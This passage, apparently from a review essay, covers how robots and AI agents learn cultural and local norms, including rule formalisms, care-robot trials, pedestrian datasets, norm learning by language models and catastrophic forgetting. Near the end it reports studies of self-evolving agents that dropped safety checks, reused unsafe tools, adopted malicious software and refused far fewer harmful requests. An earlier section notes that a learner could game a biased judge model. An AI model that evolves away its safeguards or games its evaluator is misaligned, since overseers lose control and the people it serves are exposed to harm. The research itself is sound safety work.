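The survey's scale for perceived social norms in favour of such robots averaged 5.04 in both countries, and in both, people with higher scores tended to be more accepting. A statistical method that tries to infer causes from patterns in survey answers linked acceptance directly to usefulness, interest and a lack of anger in Germany, and to trust, surprise and a lack of fear in Japan. A single survey cannot confirm that these are causes. The study also did not vary the robot's behaviour, so it cannot show whether people in the two countries differ in how they expect a robot to give way.

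In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied robots more like the one in the hospital corridor. They showed videos of four robots to 298 people with healthcare experience, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. One robot delivered supplies, one helped patients into bed, one monitored vital signs and one helped patients walk.

The researchers measured effects by η², the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for. Depending on the question, the difference between the US and Latin American groups accounted for 0.5% to 4.9% of the variation, and the type of robot for 0.3% to 1.6%. The two groups ranked the robots in similar ways, since the interaction between group and robot type accounted for at most 0.3%.

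Participants in Mexico and Chile had a more positive attitude to the delivery robot than those in the United States (an average of 5.88 out of 7, compared with 5.41), but they were less inclined to use one within the next year or two (3.67 compared with 4.85). One possible reason is that they doubt their hospitals will buy one. Londoño and colleagues note that healthcare robots are less common there and money is tighter. A difference between countries can therefore reflect budgets as well as culture. Language may also have affected the results, because the US group answered in English and the other group in Spanish.

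When participants wrote about fairness, those in Mexico and Chile mostly meant who could afford the robots, while those in the United States tended to mean biased algorithms. The ratings could not show this difference. Both groups doubted that robots should be used in psychiatric or children's care.

Londoño and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Li, Milani and colleagues, in which people in the United States and China wanted different degrees of autonomy from domestic robots. Some preferred a robot that acted on its own initiative, while others expected it to be more passive. Londoño and colleagues do not report which country's participants preferred which, or how large the difference was. The question of autonomy is still closer to a norm than most, because it concerns what a robot should do.

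*Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* describes an experiment with Dutch participants and two robots, one customised for German culture and one for Japanese culture. The experiment gave preliminary support to the idea that people more readily accept robots whose culture is closer to their own. If so, a hospital might be able to use robot settings designed for a neighbouring country, but this preliminary result is a weak basis for doing so.

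A study of norms would need to ask people about one another. Researchers could show staff in several hospitals the same clip of a robot passing a nurse, then ask what machines there usually do, what colleagues think a machine should do, and how people would react if it did something else. Paying participants for correctly predicting their colleagues' answers would discourage them from giving their own opinions instead.

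### Nationality and individual values

People within a country also differ in their values. Marchesi and colleagues compared nationality and individual values as predictors of behaviour in an online ball-tossing game. They analysed data from 57 British and 58 Chinese participants, who each played with two on-screen partners, a man and the humanoid robot iCub. Whenever participants received the ball, they had half a second to choose which partner to throw it to. Before the game, they had completed a questionnaire on collectivism, which here means sensitivity and loyalty to one's group and a preference for harmony.

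More collectivist participants threw the ball to the robot more often, and this link did not differ detectably between the two nationalities. The regression coefficient was 0.15, so each additional point on the collectivism scale multiplied the odds of choosing the robot by e^0.15, or about 1.16, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%.

The title's claim that nationality does not predict inclusion is less secure. Marchesi and colleagues report no coefficient for nationality itself in this analysis, and a sample of 115 could easily miss a modest effect. Nationality did matter in other results. Chinese participants judged the man and the robot to be less close to each other than British participants did, and nationality accounted for 6% of the variation in these judgements. Chinese participants who tended to attribute a mind to robots also threw to the robot less often, but British participants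 did not show this pattern.

The collectivism result has weaknesses too. The researchers discarded 43% of throws because participants had pressed a key within a tenth of a second, too fast for a considered choice. Each person made about 50 of the remaining throws, so the result would look more certain than it is if the analysis treated those throws as independent.

Research also suggests that broad cultural labels leave much of the variation in people's preferences for social robots unexplained. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots*, a study of German and Arab communities, found that preferences differed even among people with similar cultural backgrounds. Participants' attitudes to tradition and innovation did not fully explain the differences either.

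A norm belongs to a group in a particular setting, so a person's nationality and values are imperfect predictors of it. A Japanese nurse who has worked in Munich for twenty years probably knows what her colleagues expect in a corridor. If a robot guessed her nationality from her face and bowed only to her, it would get the local norm wrong and single her out. Its guess about what she wanted would be only slightly better than chance if it relied on differences as small as those in acceptance between Germany and Japan.

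These mistakes also repeatedly affect the same people, those who differ from the average of the group the robot assigns them to. The hospital's location is a safer clue because it concerns the setting, and a robot that relies on it treats everyone there alike. But it should only be a starting point, since two wards in the same building can have different customs.

### Places with no single set of norms

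Location is a weaker guide to people's culture in a city such as Dubai. More than 200 nationalities live and work in the United Arab Emirates, according to Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2025) in *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars*. They interviewed ten people whose organisations had used robots in Dubai's service sector, including healthcare, transport and retail.

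One organisation used the same delivery robot at the Expo 2020 world fair and in a residential area. At the fair, visitors constantly blocked the robot, touched its screen and gave it orders, even though it announced that it was making a delivery. When it tried to go round people, they kept playing with it, so the best strategy was to stop and wait until they got bored. In the residential area, where the robot worked for a year and a half, people liked it but interfered with it less.

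Steering round someone can be a courtesy in a hospital corridor, but at the fair it prolonged the game. The robot had moved only within one city, so adjusting its behaviour by country would not have helped. The interviewee thought the residents understood the robot as a delivery service. This is plausible, but residents also had much longer to get used to the robot than fair visitors did, and the comparison is based on one organisation's account.

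The interviewees disagreed about which robots would suit Dubai. Half liked the idea of highly realistic androids, and one suggested dressing them in an abaya or a kandura, traditional garments in the region. Others found such androids unsettling, and some thought that people in Arab cultures might too. Aymerich-Franch and colleagues did not interview customers, so these are the organisations' impressions of what customers want.

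If a robot cannot tell what the person in front of it expects, doing what the majority expects is not always best. Let c(a, g) be how much action a bothers a person with expectation g. The robot can choose the action that minimises the average:

Σ_g P(g) c(a, g)

Suppose 60% of people expect the robot to roll on and would be mildly annoyed if it stopped, a discomfort of 1. The other 40% expect it to stop and would be alarmed if it rolled on, a discomfort of 10. The average discomfort is 0.4 × 10 = 4 if the robot rolls on and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if it stops, so it should stop even though most people expect it to roll on. Discomfort is hard to measure, and someone has to decide how to weigh one group's alarm against another's annoyance.

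A hospital can also create shared expectations. *Equanimity in HRI* (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, 2026) suggests that a robot could show where it is going with lights or a path projected on the floor. The paper also recommends that designers involve local users, because social rules are not universal. Signs saying "Robots always stop for people" would go further, because each person would learn both what the robot will do and what everyone else has learned to expect. A norm could then form even among people with different customs.

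### Revising norms by applying them

In *We Make Up the Rules as We Go Along*, the philosophers Bertinetto and Bertram (2020) argue that people revise norms as they apply them. If so, a sign could not settle the matter permanently. In their view, people improvise whenever they apply a norm, not only when no norm is left to guide them. Williams, by contrast, treated knowledge of norms as something a social robot needs before it can improvise well.

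Bertinetto and Bertram draw on a problem Wittgenstein raised about following rules. Suppose a hospital has a rule to give people enough room. Someone still has to judge how much room a person in a wheelchair needs. A second rule could specify this, but applying that rule would also take judgement, and so on without end. At some point, people have to act without a further rule. Bertinetto and Bertram conclude that a norm exists only in the ways people apply it, so a rule nobody applies is not really a norm.

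Each time someone applies a norm, the circumstances are new and other people respond. For example, a judge may apply a law to an unusual case. If other judges find the decision convincing, it becomes a precedent and shapes how they apply the law; otherwise it has little further influence or serves only as an example of what to avoid. Nobody outside the practice has the authority to decide once and for all what a norm requires, so even a mistake can become the new norm if others adopt it.

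Norms can also change quickly. Bertinetto and Bertram mention the spring of 2020, when people around the world were changing how they lived in response to COVID-19. A robot that offered visitors a handshake could have seemed polite in January and alarming by April, even in the same building.

The regress shows that no list of rules can guarantee that people will apply it correctly. Bertinetto and Bertram also claim that every application changes the norm, but this does not follow from the regress. A nurse who steps aside for the thousandth time to let a bed pass probably leaves the rule unchanged. Many such norms may be stable enough for a written list to remain useful for years. Bertinetto and Bertram themselves allow exceptions, such as the rules of chess, which players cannot change during a game.

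The regress arises even for a robot whose program defines "enough room" as 80 centimetres. The robot can apply this figure without any judgement, but 80 centimetres is enough only as long as people in the corridor accept it, and they may want more when someone is using a wheelchair or carrying a hot drink.

A fixed list can therefore provide sensible defaults, but someone has to notice when people no longer accept them. Safety rules, such as the ban on touching a patient's drip, are different because they do not depend on anyone's expectations.

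The robot's behaviour can change the norm too. If it always stops, staff may start to walk straight at it, and after a year they may think it rude for a machine to do anything else. A new porter with an unusual way of passing people has little influence on what everyone else does, but a manufacturer can introduce the same behaviour in a thousand hospitals with one software update. Staff may then adapt only because their objections have no effect on the robot. In Bertinetto and Bertram's account, other people's responses help determine what a norm becomes, but if the robot's list could not be changed, people would have to do all the adjusting.

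## How robots and agents learn local norms

A robot on a ward needs a way to acquire the norms of the people there and correct its mistakes, because they should not have to do all the adjusting. Engineers can write the norms as rules, train a policy on recordings of how people behave, or let the system infer the norms from people's reactions.

| Route | What it needs | How it fails | How someone could notice an error |
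|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | People who can state the norms, and sensors for every condition in them | Rules conflict, omit a case or go out of date | Software can find conflicts beforehand, but people have to notice that a rule is wrong |
| Recorded behaviour | Many hours of recordings from similar places | The policy copies accidents of the recording along with the norm | New recordings show whether it imitates well, but not whether anyone minds |
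| Reactions | Repeated encounters with people who show what they think | Polite silence looks like approval | People refuse, complain or keep away |

### Rules with exceptions

Researchers have developed a small formal language for *SLEEC* requirements, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply it to a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. In plain words, one of its rules is:

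- *when* the user is lying on the floor
- *then* call emergency support within 4 minutes
- *unless* the user does not agree to the call, in which case do not call for 4 minutes

Ethicists, lawyers, developers and users work out such rules together. They start from a principle, here respect for the user's autonomy, and choose something observable to stand for it, such as the user's agreement. They then check that the robot can detect that agreement, for example by recognising speech. Calinescu and colleagues think the project should stop if the group cannot find rules that the robot's abilities support.

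Another rule requires the robot to call emergency support within 2 minutes when the smoke alarm sounds. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds one minute later. The fire rule requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids any call before the fourth, so the robot cannot obey both.

Software can find such conflicts before anyone builds the robot. One tool translates the rules into a model of events and their timing, then searches for a sequence in which two rules cannot both hold. Another translates them all into logic and checks whether they allow something they should prevent, or prevent something the robot should do. Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the conflict by shortening the ban on calls to one minute. It might be better to ban only calls about the fall, since someone who refuses help after falling has not refused help in a fire.

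Some conflicts between rules require a choice between values. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one rule that requires a message to a caregiver and another that blocks it. The rule requiring the message protects the user from harm, and the rule blocking it protects the user's autonomy and privacy. A program can identify the conflict, but people have to decide which value matters more.

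Exceptions can also have exceptions. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a robot should open the curtains unless the user is undressed, but should open them even then if the user is highly distressed. A program that checked the exceptions in order and stopped at the first that applied would keep the curtains closed for a user who was both undressed and highly distressed, so in SLEEC rules the last exception that applies takes precedence. Because "unless" is ambiguous, the paper recommends rewriting such rules as explicit if-then-else instructions, though someone must still decide how much distress counts as high.

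Checking that the rules are consistent with one another cannot show that they match what people want. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that any formal guarantee holds only relative to a specification, and they list encoding social norms as a major unsolved problem. They also want a way to rank social failures by severity, since standing too close to someone is usually less serious than dropping an object the person is helping to carry.

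### Greetings by nationality

A simpler set of rules assigns one greeting to each nationality. *S.E.A.G.R* (Hussain, Bhura and colleagues, July 2026) presented a greeting robot of this kind. It scans a conference attendee's badge and looks up the nationality the attendee has provided, rather than guessing their culture from their appearance. It then bows to people from Japan, makes the namaste gesture to people from India and invites people from Germany to shake hands. If it finds no match for the badge, it nods, says hello and keeps its distance.

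The robot also uses a camera to estimate whether the attendee is relaxed, neutral or stressed. If the attendee is stressed, the robot reduces both the size and the duration of its gesture to 65% of normal. Because both shrink by the same factor, the gesture is smaller but no slower on average.

The prototype consists of a laptop, a webcam, a distance sensor and a few motors. Hussain and colleagues have not tested it with users. They acknowledge that a machine performing a bow or namaste could seem patronising. The robot would not detect this, because its table cannot change in response to signs of discomfort. They propose letting people choose a greeting at registration. Where nobody wears a badge, the robot could begin with a neutral greeting and adapt to the reply.

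An earlier project, CARESSES, tested cultural settings on people by placing the humanoid robot Pepper in care homes in England and Japan during 2019 (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021, *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*). Residents had up to 18 hours with it over two weeks. One version of the robot chose its greetings and topics based on whether a resident identified as English, Indian or Japanese. A generic version chose them without this information, so it might bow to an English resident and ask about sumo wrestling. Both versions learned individual preferences during the second week. A third group of residents received no robot.

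*The CARESSES study protocol* planned for 45 residents, 15 from each culture, but only 33 completed the trial, including three Japanese residents. Average emotional wellbeing, on a 100-point scale, rose from 83.0 to 89.3 with the culturally informed robot, barely changed with the generic one (74.2 to 74.9) and fell from 82.8 to 67.6 without a robot. The difference between the culturally informed robot and no robot was statistically significant, but it could reflect the company of any robot, or the disappointment of residents who had wanted one.

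Comparing the two robots is a better test of cultural knowledge, but the results were weaker. Papadopoulos and colleagues report differences in overall mental health and in how far emotional problems limited daily life, but neither quite reached statistical significance. Residents rated the informed robot's cultural competence at 20.8 out of 28 in the first week and 22.4 in the second, and the generic robot's at 19.5 and then 21.3. The generic robot's score therefore rose slightly more, although the researchers describe the informed robot as having improved more overall. Learning about the individual may matter as much as starting with the right culture, but the trial, with 11 or 12 people in each group, was too small to tell.

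### Recordings of people and robots

People often follow norms they would struggle to put into words, such as how closely to pass a stranger. A robot could learn these from recordings. In July 2026, Marpally, Wang and colleagues released a dataset for this purpose in *ACME*. Eight teams collected it at seven universities and Miraikan, a Japanese science museum. Three of the sites were in the United States, two in Japan, and one each in Singapore, Spain and Germany.

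The teams used seven kinds of robot, including robot dogs, a small rover, service robots and suitcase-shaped robots that a person guides by hand. People controlled all of them. Remote operators stayed as far away as they safely could so that passers-by would think the robot was autonomous. The dataset contains 29.35 hours of recordings from the robots and 43.5 hours from overhead cameras, with about 72,100 pedestrian paths that software traced and people checked.

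Whenever two moving pedestrians came within four metres of each other, the researchers found the point where they were closest and noted which side each person was on. In Germany and the United States, people overwhelmingly passed on the right. In Japan and Singapore, they tended to pass on the left, as traffic does there, but less strongly, especially in narrow corridors. A fixed rule to keep left would describe people's behaviour better in an open hall than in a tight corridor, but a policy trained on the recordings might learn that difference.

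Other differences are harder to attribute to culture. Pedestrians walked faster in Bonn and Singapore, but all the Bonn sites and many of the Singapore ones were outdoors. Visitors to Miraikan walked slowly, as people do in museums. People left less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas. In open areas, the space they left in front of them was similar across the locations. Germany and Singapore each had only one team, so the data don't show whether differences there come from the country or the particular place. The Spanish team had no overhead camera, so these comparisons cover only the other four countries.

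A policy can also learn differences between countries that don't come from local norms. In Singapore and Spain, remote operators could make the robot say "Excuse me" or "Please give way". In Japan, the person guiding the suitcase spoke instead, and passers-by responded mainly to that person. The remote operators used speech much more, partly because they had less control over the robot. A policy trained on all these recordings might learn to talk more in Singapore than in Japan, even though the difference came from how people operated the robots.

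Engineers usually test such a policy by comparing its path with the one a person chose. Marpally and colleagues found that ViNT, an existing navigation model, ended up an average of 0.85 metres from the human operator's position in ACME, compared with 0.46 metres in an older dataset it had partly learned from. The new recordings are harder to imitate, but crowding could explain this just as well as culture. A conventional route planner failed more than twice as often per minute in ACME as in the older dataset, mainly because someone was standing where it was supposed to go.

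A robot that imitated people perfectly could still be rude. On a hospital ward, for example, everyone might talk at night but think people should whisper. To learn what people think others should do, researchers would have to ask the people in the recordings or observe how they respond when someone behaves differently.

### Learning a norm through repeated conversations

Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested whether language models can infer norms from such responses. They used an AI model to write 1,264 scenarios based on existing collections of cultural norms: 359 for Japan, 333 for New Zealand, 242 for Saudi Arabia, 216 for France and 114 for China. In each scenario, a "learner" model pursues a goal in conversation with a simulated partner. The partner has a hidden list of norms, which it must not explain or hint at, and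 grants the learner's request only if the learner follows every norm on the list.

In one scenario, the learner wants a freight contract from a logistics director in New Zealand. She jokes and seems relaxed, but expects practical figures, plain speaking and no attempt to renegotiate after they agree. If the learner mistakes her manner for a lack of seriousness and stays vague, she declines. The conversation lasts at most four turns.

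A judge model then compares the conversation with the list. It gives a score of 1 if the learner showed every norm, 0 if it missed some but violated none, and −1 if it violated any. Liu and colleagues report this score rather than how often the learner's requests succeeded, because a request can fail for other reasons. The average score is the share of conversations in which the learner showed every norm minus the share in which it violated any.

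The researchers tested six open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters and kept their weights fixed. Besides an ordinary version of each model, they tested three others:

- *Situational reasoning* makes the model write one sentence about its goal and the relevant norms before each reply.
- *Turn-by-turn memory* has the model update a record of the partner's beliefs, desires and intentions during the conversation.
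- *Reflective memory* has the model review the whole conversation and its score afterwards, write down general norms, and retrieve them in similar situations.

The main experiment used 50 scenarios from each country and repeated them in three episodes. The table gives the average scores. For both kinds of memory, the final scores are averages over the second and third episodes, when the model could draw on its earlier encounters.

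| Learner | Ordinary | Reasoning | Turn-by-turn memory | Reflective memory, first episode | Reflective memory, later episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
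| Llama3-3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.13 | −0.06 |

Reasoning helped some models and made one worse. Turn-by-turn memory helped the Gemma and Qwen models but lowered the scores of both Llama models, while reflective memory helped all six. Liu and colleagues suspect that frequent updates amplify noise in individual turns, much as a high learning rate made the delivery robot adjust too much to the last person it met.

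Most of the improvement from reflective memory appeared by the second episode, and the third did not reliably add more. In a longer test, Gemma4-E4B's score rose from 0.21 in the first episode to 0.35 in the fifth. Even the best learner scored far below the maximum of 1, and both Llama models still violated norms more often than they fully satisfied them.

All the models scored highest on New Zealand and generally lowest on China and Japan. With reflective memory, Gemma4-E4B reached 0.51 for New Zealand but only 0.23 for both China and Japan. Liu and colleagues suggest that biases in the training data may be responsible. The scoring could also contribute. A learner must show every norm listed for a scenario to score 1, and some scenarios list one norm while others list three, so a country with more of the longer lists would tend to score lower.

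A model could also write down roughly the right norm but fail to follow it. The researchers measured how close in meaning the inferred norms were to the hidden ones. The larger Gemma model inferred norms hardly better than the smaller one but scored much higher, apparently because it applied them better. The two Qwen models also inferred norms about equally well, but the smaller one scored slightly higher. The inferred norms could also be vague. Gemma4-E4B learned from one Japanese scenario to respect the host's pace, whereas the hidden norm was that a host often greets everyone with a short speech before business begins.

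### Recalling a culture or learning a norm

A model may have learned about Japanese business etiquette in training, so reflection might only help it draw on that knowledge. In the repeated episodes, it could also retrieve notes from the same scenario. Liu and colleagues therefore tested two models on scenarios the models had not encountered before. Norms from the earlier conversations raised Gemma4-E4B's average by 0.12 and Qwen3-8B's by 0.06, although Qwen3-8B did not improve on Saudi Arabia. Reflective memory also helped when the conversations were in Chinese, French, Japanese and Arabic.

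The test with invented norms is more informative about learning. The researchers reversed parts of 15 real norms. In one case, the learner had to show special respect to children instead of older people. The partner had a generic name and no stated culture, so the model could not rely on a stereotype. Gemma4-E4B scored −0.42 without memory and −0.03 with it. This is evidence that the model can learn a norm that contradicts its expectations, but the test had only 15 scenarios, and the upward trend across episodes was not statistically significant.

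### Simulated partners and machine judges

The simulated partner refuses whenever the learner misses a norm, while a real person may overlook a mistake, agree out of politeness or refuse because of a bad day. The learner also receives a score after each conversation. The feedback in the study is therefore much clearer than it would be in a hospital, where a nurse who steps aside for a robot doesn't score its behaviour.

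The same model, Gemma4-31B, played the partner and the judge. It kept no memory of the conversation when it changed roles, but it could make the same mistake about a norm in both. In a sample of 60 conversations, human evaluators accepted 91.7% of its judgements, compared with 73.3% for the other model the researchers considered. That rate is respectable, but the improvements being judged are small. A gain of 0.2 could come from one conversation in ten changing from a violation to a complete success, which is close to the 8.3% of judgements the evaluators rejected.

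The same judge scores every version, so random scoring errors would not favour the learner with reflective memory. A consistent error could favour it, because this learner receives the judge's scores and revises its norms to raise them. If the judge overvalued elaborate politeness, the learner might become more elaborately polite and score higher, even if people found it tiresome.

Another AI model found that the partner gave the answer away in 8.3% of 60 successful conversations. These leaks could affect more than these conversations, because a learner can store a leaked norm and reuse it in later episodes.

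People from the five countries reviewed 100 scenarios and considered 96% of them plausible and 90% free of stereotypes. These ratings support the scenarios, but they don't show that the partner reacts realistically to a mistake. In a stronger test, the models would learn in simulation and then talk with people from each country, who would judge them without seeing the list of norms. Researchers would also have to test a robot's movements, since a learner in this study could bow by writing that it did.

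### What to do before the norm is known

When a robot meets its first person in a new hospital, it has no earlier reactions to learn from. It could act cautiously, or it could ask or copy the people around it.

Whether caution is safe depends on the setting. Suppose the delivery robot always keeps a metre and a half away from everyone. At a shift change, no route through the corridor satisfies this rule, so the robot stops and blocks a patient's bed. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot" problem, and Marpally and colleagues warn that training a robot to keep a fixed distance is likely to cause it in crowded or narrow places.

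A robot cannot rely on asking the user when the user is unable to answer. Under the SLEEC rule for falls, the robot calls for help unless the user does not agree. An unconscious user cannot agree, so a robot that treated silence as refusal would not call when the user most needed help. The rule needs another condition to distinguish refusal from an inability to respond.

A robot that copies the people around it may adopt a norm that applies only to people. In the ACME recordings, pedestrians in crowded places follow one another closely, which helps them form lanes. If the delivery robot followed a patient on crutches at the same distance, the patient might reasonably fear that its heavy cabinet would run into them.

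How long people spend with a robot also matters. Residents spent hours with the generic CARESSES robot, so it could begin with the wrong greeting and still receive nearly as high a rating as the informed one. A visitor in a corridor may meet the delivery robot only once, so it has less chance to recover from a bad guess.

Whether to ask also depends on how much the question bothers people. In the earlier example of a corridor with mixed expectations, stopping for everyone caused an average discomfort of 0.6. A correct answer would remove that discomfort, so asking each person is worthwhile only if the question causes less than 0.6. Interrupting a busy nurse to ask how to pass her probably causes more discomfort than that.

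The robot's installers could instead ask the ward's staff once, before its first shift, and use their answers for thousands of encounters. They should ask cleaners, porters and patients as well as the ward manager, who may know the official rule but not how people pass one another at six in the morning.

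## How behaviour drifts over long use

*Drift* is a change over time in the world, the user or the system's own behaviour that makes earlier tests less valid. For example, the answers a hospital ward's staff give before a robot's first shift may be wrong a year later. By then people have left, the hospital has moved the beds, and the robot may have learned from thousands of encounters. The term covers four problems, which need different remedies.

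| What changes | Example | Can it happen if the policy and its memory never change? |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The hospital replaces its swing doors with sliding ones | Yes |
| The user | A patient regains strength and needs less support | Yes |
| The system's skills | After training on lifts, the robot can no longer open doors | No |
| The system's dispositions | The robot could still wait outside a closed ward, but now it tends to go in | No |

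A disposition here means what a system tends to do when it could do something else. Lost skills and changed dispositions are both behavioural drift, because the system responds differently to the same inputs than it did before.

### A mobility aid for a growing child

Freezing a system after its tests to prevent drift would fail in an example from Abeywickrama and colleagues, a mobility device for children with disabilities. As a child's perception, thinking, emotions and movement develop, the child needs different kinds and amounts of help, and needs it more or less often.

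Suppose the device is a powered wheelchair that blends the child's steering with its own:

steering = (1 − k) × the child's command + k × the chair's correction

When the child is four, setting k to 0.6 keeps the chair clear of door frames. By seven, the child steers well, and the same setting makes the chair resist turns the child meant to take. The chair still responds to each input exactly as it did in its tests, but that response is now wrong. Lowering k as the child improved would have been better for the child, even though the chair's behaviour would have drifted from what was tested.

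Wanted drift can also go wrong. At k = 0.6 the chair prevents many collisions the child would have caused, so a low collision count doesn't show that the child has improved. If the chair raises k after a hesitant week, the child gets less practice and may stay hesitant, which seems to justify the higher setting. A therapist could set limits on k and occasionally lower it in an empty room to see how the child manages.

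Abeywickrama and colleagues note that such drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring:

- *Sudden drift* replaces one pattern with another within a short time, as when an operation changes how the child can move. Older data then become misleading almost at once.
- *Gradual drift* proceeds in small steps. If the right value of k falls by 0.004 a week, no week looks different from the one before, but after three years the child needs almost no correction.
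- *Recurring drift* brings back an earlier pattern, as when the child tires every afternoon. A chair that relearned its setting each time would always be late, so it should keep both settings and switch between them.

### How new training erases old skills

A neural network that keeps learning to stay current risks catastrophic forgetting, in which it loses old skills as it learns new ones, because its skills share the same weights. Training on a new task moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the new examples. This calculation leaves out the old tasks, so it may change a weight that an old skill depends on and ruin that skill.

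A policy with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose it sets the gripping force a from two features, where x₁ is 1 whenever the robot holds something and x₂ is 1 only if the object is a metal tray:

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A tray needs a force of 1, which the robot gets from weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Engineers then train the policy on paper cups, which need a force of 0.2. If y is the right force and η a small step size, each training step changes a weight by

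Δwᵢ = −η(a − y)xᵢ

For a cup, x₂ is 0, so training on cups leaves w₂ unchanged while w₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The robot now holds cups correctly but grips trays with a force of only 0.7, and they slip. The same policy could have handled both objects with w₁ at 0.2 and w₂ at 0.8, but training on cups alone could not produce those weights.

*Replay* mixes recordings of old tasks into the new training. Each tray example pushes both weights up and each cup example pulls w₁ down again, until the weights settle at 0.2 and 0.8. But someone has to keep the recordings, which a hospital may not want to do if patients appear in them.

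Engineers can instead penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. A well-known method of this kind, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimises

error on the new task + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

where Fᵢ estimates how important weight i was and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, both weights matter equally for trays. If λFᵢ is 1 and the error on cups is (w₁ − 0.2)², training stops at w₁ = 0.35. The robot then grips cups too hard, at 0.35, and trays too loosely, at 0.85. The penalty has limited the damage, but it gives the algorithm no reason to raise w₂.

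RL Token used a third remedy, freezing the old weights and training a separate small module for each new task. This preserves the old skills, but the system has to choose the right module, and practice at one task cannot improve another.

### Do large pretrained policies forget less?

Much of the early research on forgetting in robots used small policies trained from scratch. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares such policies with two large pretrained ones, π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. Each learned a series of tasks from LIBERO, the simulated household benchmark, while replaying some data from earlier tasks. When replaying 2% of the old data, the large models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points of their earlier success rate, compared with 40 to 50 for the small ones. When replaying 20%, the large models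 lost almost nothing.

Without replay, the models forgot heavily. On LIBERO's object tasks, π0 lost an average of 70 points when it trained on one task after another and 61 with the EWC penalty added, but it lost none with replay.

Pretraining explains only part of the difference. A version of π0 that started from random weights also forgot almost nothing with 20% replay, while a small policy with a similar success rate lost 19 points. The design or size of π0 must therefore have helped too. Pretraining helped most clearly when there was little to replay, and it also made the models better at the tasks in the first place.

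In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) doubt that simulation results carry over to real robots. LIBERO's tasks resemble one another, and the models may have seen them in pretraining. Earlier studies also scaled the robot's movements using statistics from every task in the series, including those it had not yet learned. The researchers therefore trained π0.5 on ten tasks with real robot arms, such as hanging up a cup and folding a T-shirt. The table gives average scores out of 100, with partial credit, after training on all five tasks in a group.

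| Training | Five one-armed tasks | Five two-armed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One task after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| All tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |

When a robot learned new tasks without replaying demonstrations of old ones, its score for hanging up a cup fell to zero. Replaying a small number of old demonstrations prevented this. While the robot learned its fifth one-armed task, engineers kept only 25 of the 500 demonstrations of each earlier task and used them in about a fifth of the training steps. When they replayed old data in only 5% of steps, the robot lost 21 points on earlier tasks. When they replayed it in 50% of steps, the robot retained the old tasks best but learned new ones less well.

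Replay also beat training on all the tasks together, but this advantage is less certain. On the one-armed tasks, most of it came from one task, pressing a button, where joint training scored only 33.

The two studies' titles suggest opposite conclusions, but their results are similar. Large policies forget badly without replay, both on real robots and in simulation, but forget little with a modest amount of it. Real tasks can differ more from each other than simulated ones, though. When Zhu and colleagues alternated between one-armed and two-armed tasks, training on the one-armed tasks suppressed the other arm's movements, and they had to replay two-armed tasks more often.

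A skill that seems lost may still be partly there. In the simulated study, a few steps of further training quickly restored π0's performance on old tasks. However, the robot will keep failing until someone notices and trains it further.

### How a self-evolving agent changes itself

Some AI agents can also change without any engineer choosing the new training data. A *self-evolving agent* rewrites its own memory, prompts, tools or weights from its experience. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write θ for everything about the agent that can change. After a task, an update function f uses the record of what the agent did, τ, and the feedback it received, r, to produce a new version:

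θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Suppose a hospital uses such an agent to plan deliveries. It might note that a certain porter opens doors quickly (memory), write a small program that finds the shortest route (a tool), drop a check that rarely finds anything (workflow) or retrain its language model on its best plans (weights). Each of these changes could speed up deliveries but could also make the plans less safe.

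Much depends on how the agent chooses which changes to keep. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates proposing an update from selecting it, and warns that success at one task does not justify applying the lesson everywhere. If an agent drops a check because ten deliveries went well without it, it may still have no evidence about the rare delivery for which someone added the check.

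### Misevolution by four routes

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean self-evolution that leads to undesirable or harmful results. They tested for it separately in weights, memory, tools and workflow.

| What changed | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trained on tasks it had generated itself | Every model tested became less safe |
| Memory | Collected strategies from three rounds of coding tasks | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
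| Tools it made | Wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one | 65.5% of cases were unsafe on average |
| Tools it found | Decided whether to adopt software with hidden malicious code | The most cautious model refused 7.3% of the time |
| Workflow | Reorganised its own steps over 20 rounds to write better code | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

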